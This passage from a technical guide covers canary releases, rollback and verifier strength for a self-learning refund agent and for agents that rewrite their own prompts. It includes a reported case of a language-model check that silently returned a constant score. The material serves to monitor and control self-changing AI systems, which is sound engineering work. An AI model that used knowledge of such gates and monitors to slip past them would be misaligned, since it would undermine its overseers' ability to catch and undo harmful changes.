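Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment whose results the operator compares with those of the rest of the system, the control. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. This limits the damage but makes the fault harder to see in the overall figures, so the operator should track each version separately. Google also warns against replacing the whole system and comparing results before and after. With that method, the shop could mistake the Christmas returns for an effect of the new threshold. The cases can shift during the trial even with a control group, so *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats the comparison length and the rollback margin as things to test.

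A canary for 0.77 has to be fairly large because the update affects so few requests. A canary covering 5% of customers for four weeks would change the decision on only about three requests. Covering 20% for eight weeks would change about 23, of which an average of 0.7 would be fraudulent. Disputes take too long to arrive, so staff should examine each of these payments the next day.

Suppose the shop stops the trial at the third fraud. If fraud is as rare as expected, the trial has about a 3% chance of stopping by mistake. The chance of stopping is about 16% if fraud is twice as common as expected, and about 67% if it is five times as common. So the canary can catch large faults, but the estimate of fraud losses has to come from the guard's earlier check.

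The shop should write down the plan before the first payment:

| Item | Plan for 0.77 |
|---|---|
| Versions | 0.77 and 0.80, with the same scoring model |
| Scope | A random 20% of home customers for eight weeks, and refunds of up to €500 |
| Pass | Faster refunds than in the control group, and no reason to stop |
| Stop | A third fraud, five extra automatic payments in one day, or any change to the scoring model |
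| Who may stop | The guard's code, the refund manager or the engineer on duty, without asking anyone |
| After a stop | 0.80 for everyone, and a staff review of the extra payments |

Lonkar recommends setting the scope, length and approval level according to the risk of the change, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, the shop might raise the limit to four frauds after the third one. Looking at the results every day would also make an ordinary significance test unreliable. With a fixed limit on frauds over the whole trial, the chance of a false alarm stays at 3% however often anyone looks.

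The candidate must not change during the canary. If the learner lowers 0.77 to 0.75 after four quiet weeks, those weeks provide no evidence about requests between 0.75 and 0.77. Lonkar would treat 0.75 as a new candidate, unless the shop has a separate, justified method for testing an agent that keeps learning. Google similarly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem.

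*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working agent that rewrites its own prompts, usually weekly. A new prompt goes live only after offline checks and a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous one. LinkedIn tests new ways of working first on new tasks with little traffic. In a two-week trial, the share of users who resolved a question without human help rose by 9.0 percentage points, and correct routing rose by 30.6 points. The trial compared the whole new system with a hand-written one, so we can't tell how much the staging contributed. The trial's design is still useful for the refund shop. Each user stayed with one version throughout. The company had planned to run the trial for four weeks but stopped after two, using a statistical correction for checking the results early.

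### Restoring the old version

A stopped canary is useful only if the old version really comes back. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, studied this for agents that change themselves, using two measures on a fixed set of tasks that the agent either passes or fails:

- Restoration fidelity is the share of tasks with the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- Blast radius is the share of tasks whose outcome differed from the original agent's while the change was in place.

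Language-model agents don't always behave the same way twice, so Wang and Qi first ran an unchanged agent against itself on simulated airline customer service. The outcome differed on 5% of 20 tasks and, in a separate measurement, on 8% of 50 tasks. Only differences beyond this baseline count as effects of a change.

When they restored a prompt from a stored copy, fidelity was again 95%, equal to the baseline. They then hid the old prompt and had a language model write an undo, as a system would have to do if nobody had kept a copy. Its three attempts had a fidelity of 75%, 83% and 90%, compared with a baseline of 98% on the 30 tasks used for this test. The attempts were similar, so they are more like one example than three. The gate also refused all of them, so none would have gone live. Still, it is worth keeping the old version, which is easy to do.

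Three accepted prompt changes altered the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, which is on average 17 percentage points above the baseline. The success rate hardly moved because, in total, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. A guard that monitored only the average would have missed most of these changes.

Blast radius counts changed outcomes without measuring how much they matter. In the refund agent, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.77 changes the decision on only 1.5% of requests, but every change is from "send to staff" to "pay". After a stop, the shop first restores the threshold, the scoring model and any memory entries that the agent stored during the trial. Because this doesn't reverse the extra payments, the shop then lists them, asks for money back where it can, and marks them in the ledger so that the learner doesn't treat wrongful approvals as good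 examples.

Both jobs need practice. Lonkar recommends testing the full rollback procedure in advance, including tool versions, routing and stored data. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o completely, even with the earlier model available.

### Measuring the check itself

Wang and Qi allow a change to go live without a person's approval only if the system has kept the old version and somebody has measured how reliable the check is. They call this reliability verifier strength and measure it by comparing the check's decisions with those of a trusted reference. If the check accepts $a$ good runs and $b$ bad ones, and rejects $c$ good runs and $d$ bad ones, its strength is

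$$\sigma = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}.$$

A check has a strength of 1 if agreement is perfect and 0 if it always gives the same answer. In one test, a language model judged 80 runs of the airline agent. It accepted 30 good runs and four bad ones, and rejected eight good runs and 38 bad ones, for a strength of 0.70. All 12 errors came from three tasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.36 to 1.00.

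A check on the researchers' own platform had failed without anyone noticing. The check used a language model to score sets of training data, and the model was supposed to give a lower score if most examples came from one source. In one test, it gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. The same failure occurred in nine of 37 configurations, all with the smallest of three models. A clearer prompt solved the problem by setting a maximum score of 0.10 for data with more than half the examples from one source. The model stayed within that limit in all 30 matched runs, compared with none under the original wording.

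The builder can catch this fault by removing the information a check should respond to and seeing whether the score changes. For the refund guard, the builder would delete the fraud records from a copy of its data. If the guard's decision on 0.72 stays the same, the guard isn't using those records.

There is less evidence that a weaker check leads to worse changes. Wang and Qi simulated weaker checks by randomly reversing some of the reference's decisions. When the check's strength was near zero, the chosen change solved 6.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the one a perfect check would have chosen. This could be chance, since there were only 20 test tasks, and a second set of tasks showed no trend, so Wang and Qi don't recommend a general minimum strength. The only changes they tested from start to finish were prompt changes, so their advice on skills and weights follows from the definitions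 rather than experiments.

### When re-derivation is worth its cost

A second check pays for itself if

$$p \times c \times L > K + D.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a released update is harmful, $c$ is the chance that the check catches it, and $L$ is the loss avoided by catching it. $K$ is the cost of the check, and $D$ is the cost of the delay.

The builder should estimate $c$ from updates that have already passed the gate. In the test with inserted faults, the guard caught 90% of all harmful updates but only 12 of the 20 that the gate missed, so $c$ is 0.6. The avoided loss depends on what happens later. The bad threshold that cost €15,000 in an earlier example would have cost €3,000 if a canary had limited it to 20% of customers.

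Suppose the guard can look up confirmed frauds for €50 with a day's delay, or have staff investigate 120 fresh requests for €600 with four weeks' delay. A good update brings in about €43 a week, so the total costs are about €56 and €773. If each check catches 60% of the harmful updates that reach it, it is worth doing when $p$ is above these values:

| Check | Without a canary | With a canary |
|---|---|---|
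| Look up confirmed frauds | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Investigate 120 fresh requests | 8.6% | 43% |

If 5% of released updates are harmful, the shop should always look up the frauds but skip the investigation. The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing good updates. If the lookup refused 10% of good updates and each refusal cost a full year's benefit of €2,250, the lookup's cost would rise by about €200. Without a canary, it would then be worthwhile only if more than about 3% of released updates were harmful. The real cost would probably be lower, because the shop could retest a refused update. Averages can also mislead if a single loss could ruin the shop, so it should check any update that could cause such a loss, whatever the formula gives.

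Factories have long used a simpler version of this rule. The statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the share of defective parts in a delivery with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). If inspecting a part costs €1 and accepting a defective one costs €50, the factory should inspect every part when more than 2% are defective, and otherwise none. This assumes that the defect rate is stable and that somebody keeps monitoring it. Papadakis found that the rule worked well in several manufacturing examples, but in some of them the process never became good enough to stop inspecting every part.

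A good record can justify less checking because it lowers the estimate of $p$. If 34 fully checked updates in a row were harmless, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 8.6% are harmful, and it could stop the investigations even without a canary. It would need about 480 such updates in a row before it could stop looking up frauds, which would take more than nine years at one a week, so cheap checks are worth keeping almost indefinitely.

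The record counts only for similar updates from the same learner and gate, and the shop should still investigate a random one in ten so that it notices if the rate rises. It should return to investigating every update if:

- a harmful update gets through or the guard can't explain a disagreement with the gate
- somebody changes the learner's model, the gate's test or the scoring model
- the guard starts to handle a new market or larger refunds
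- the mix of requests shifts noticeably.
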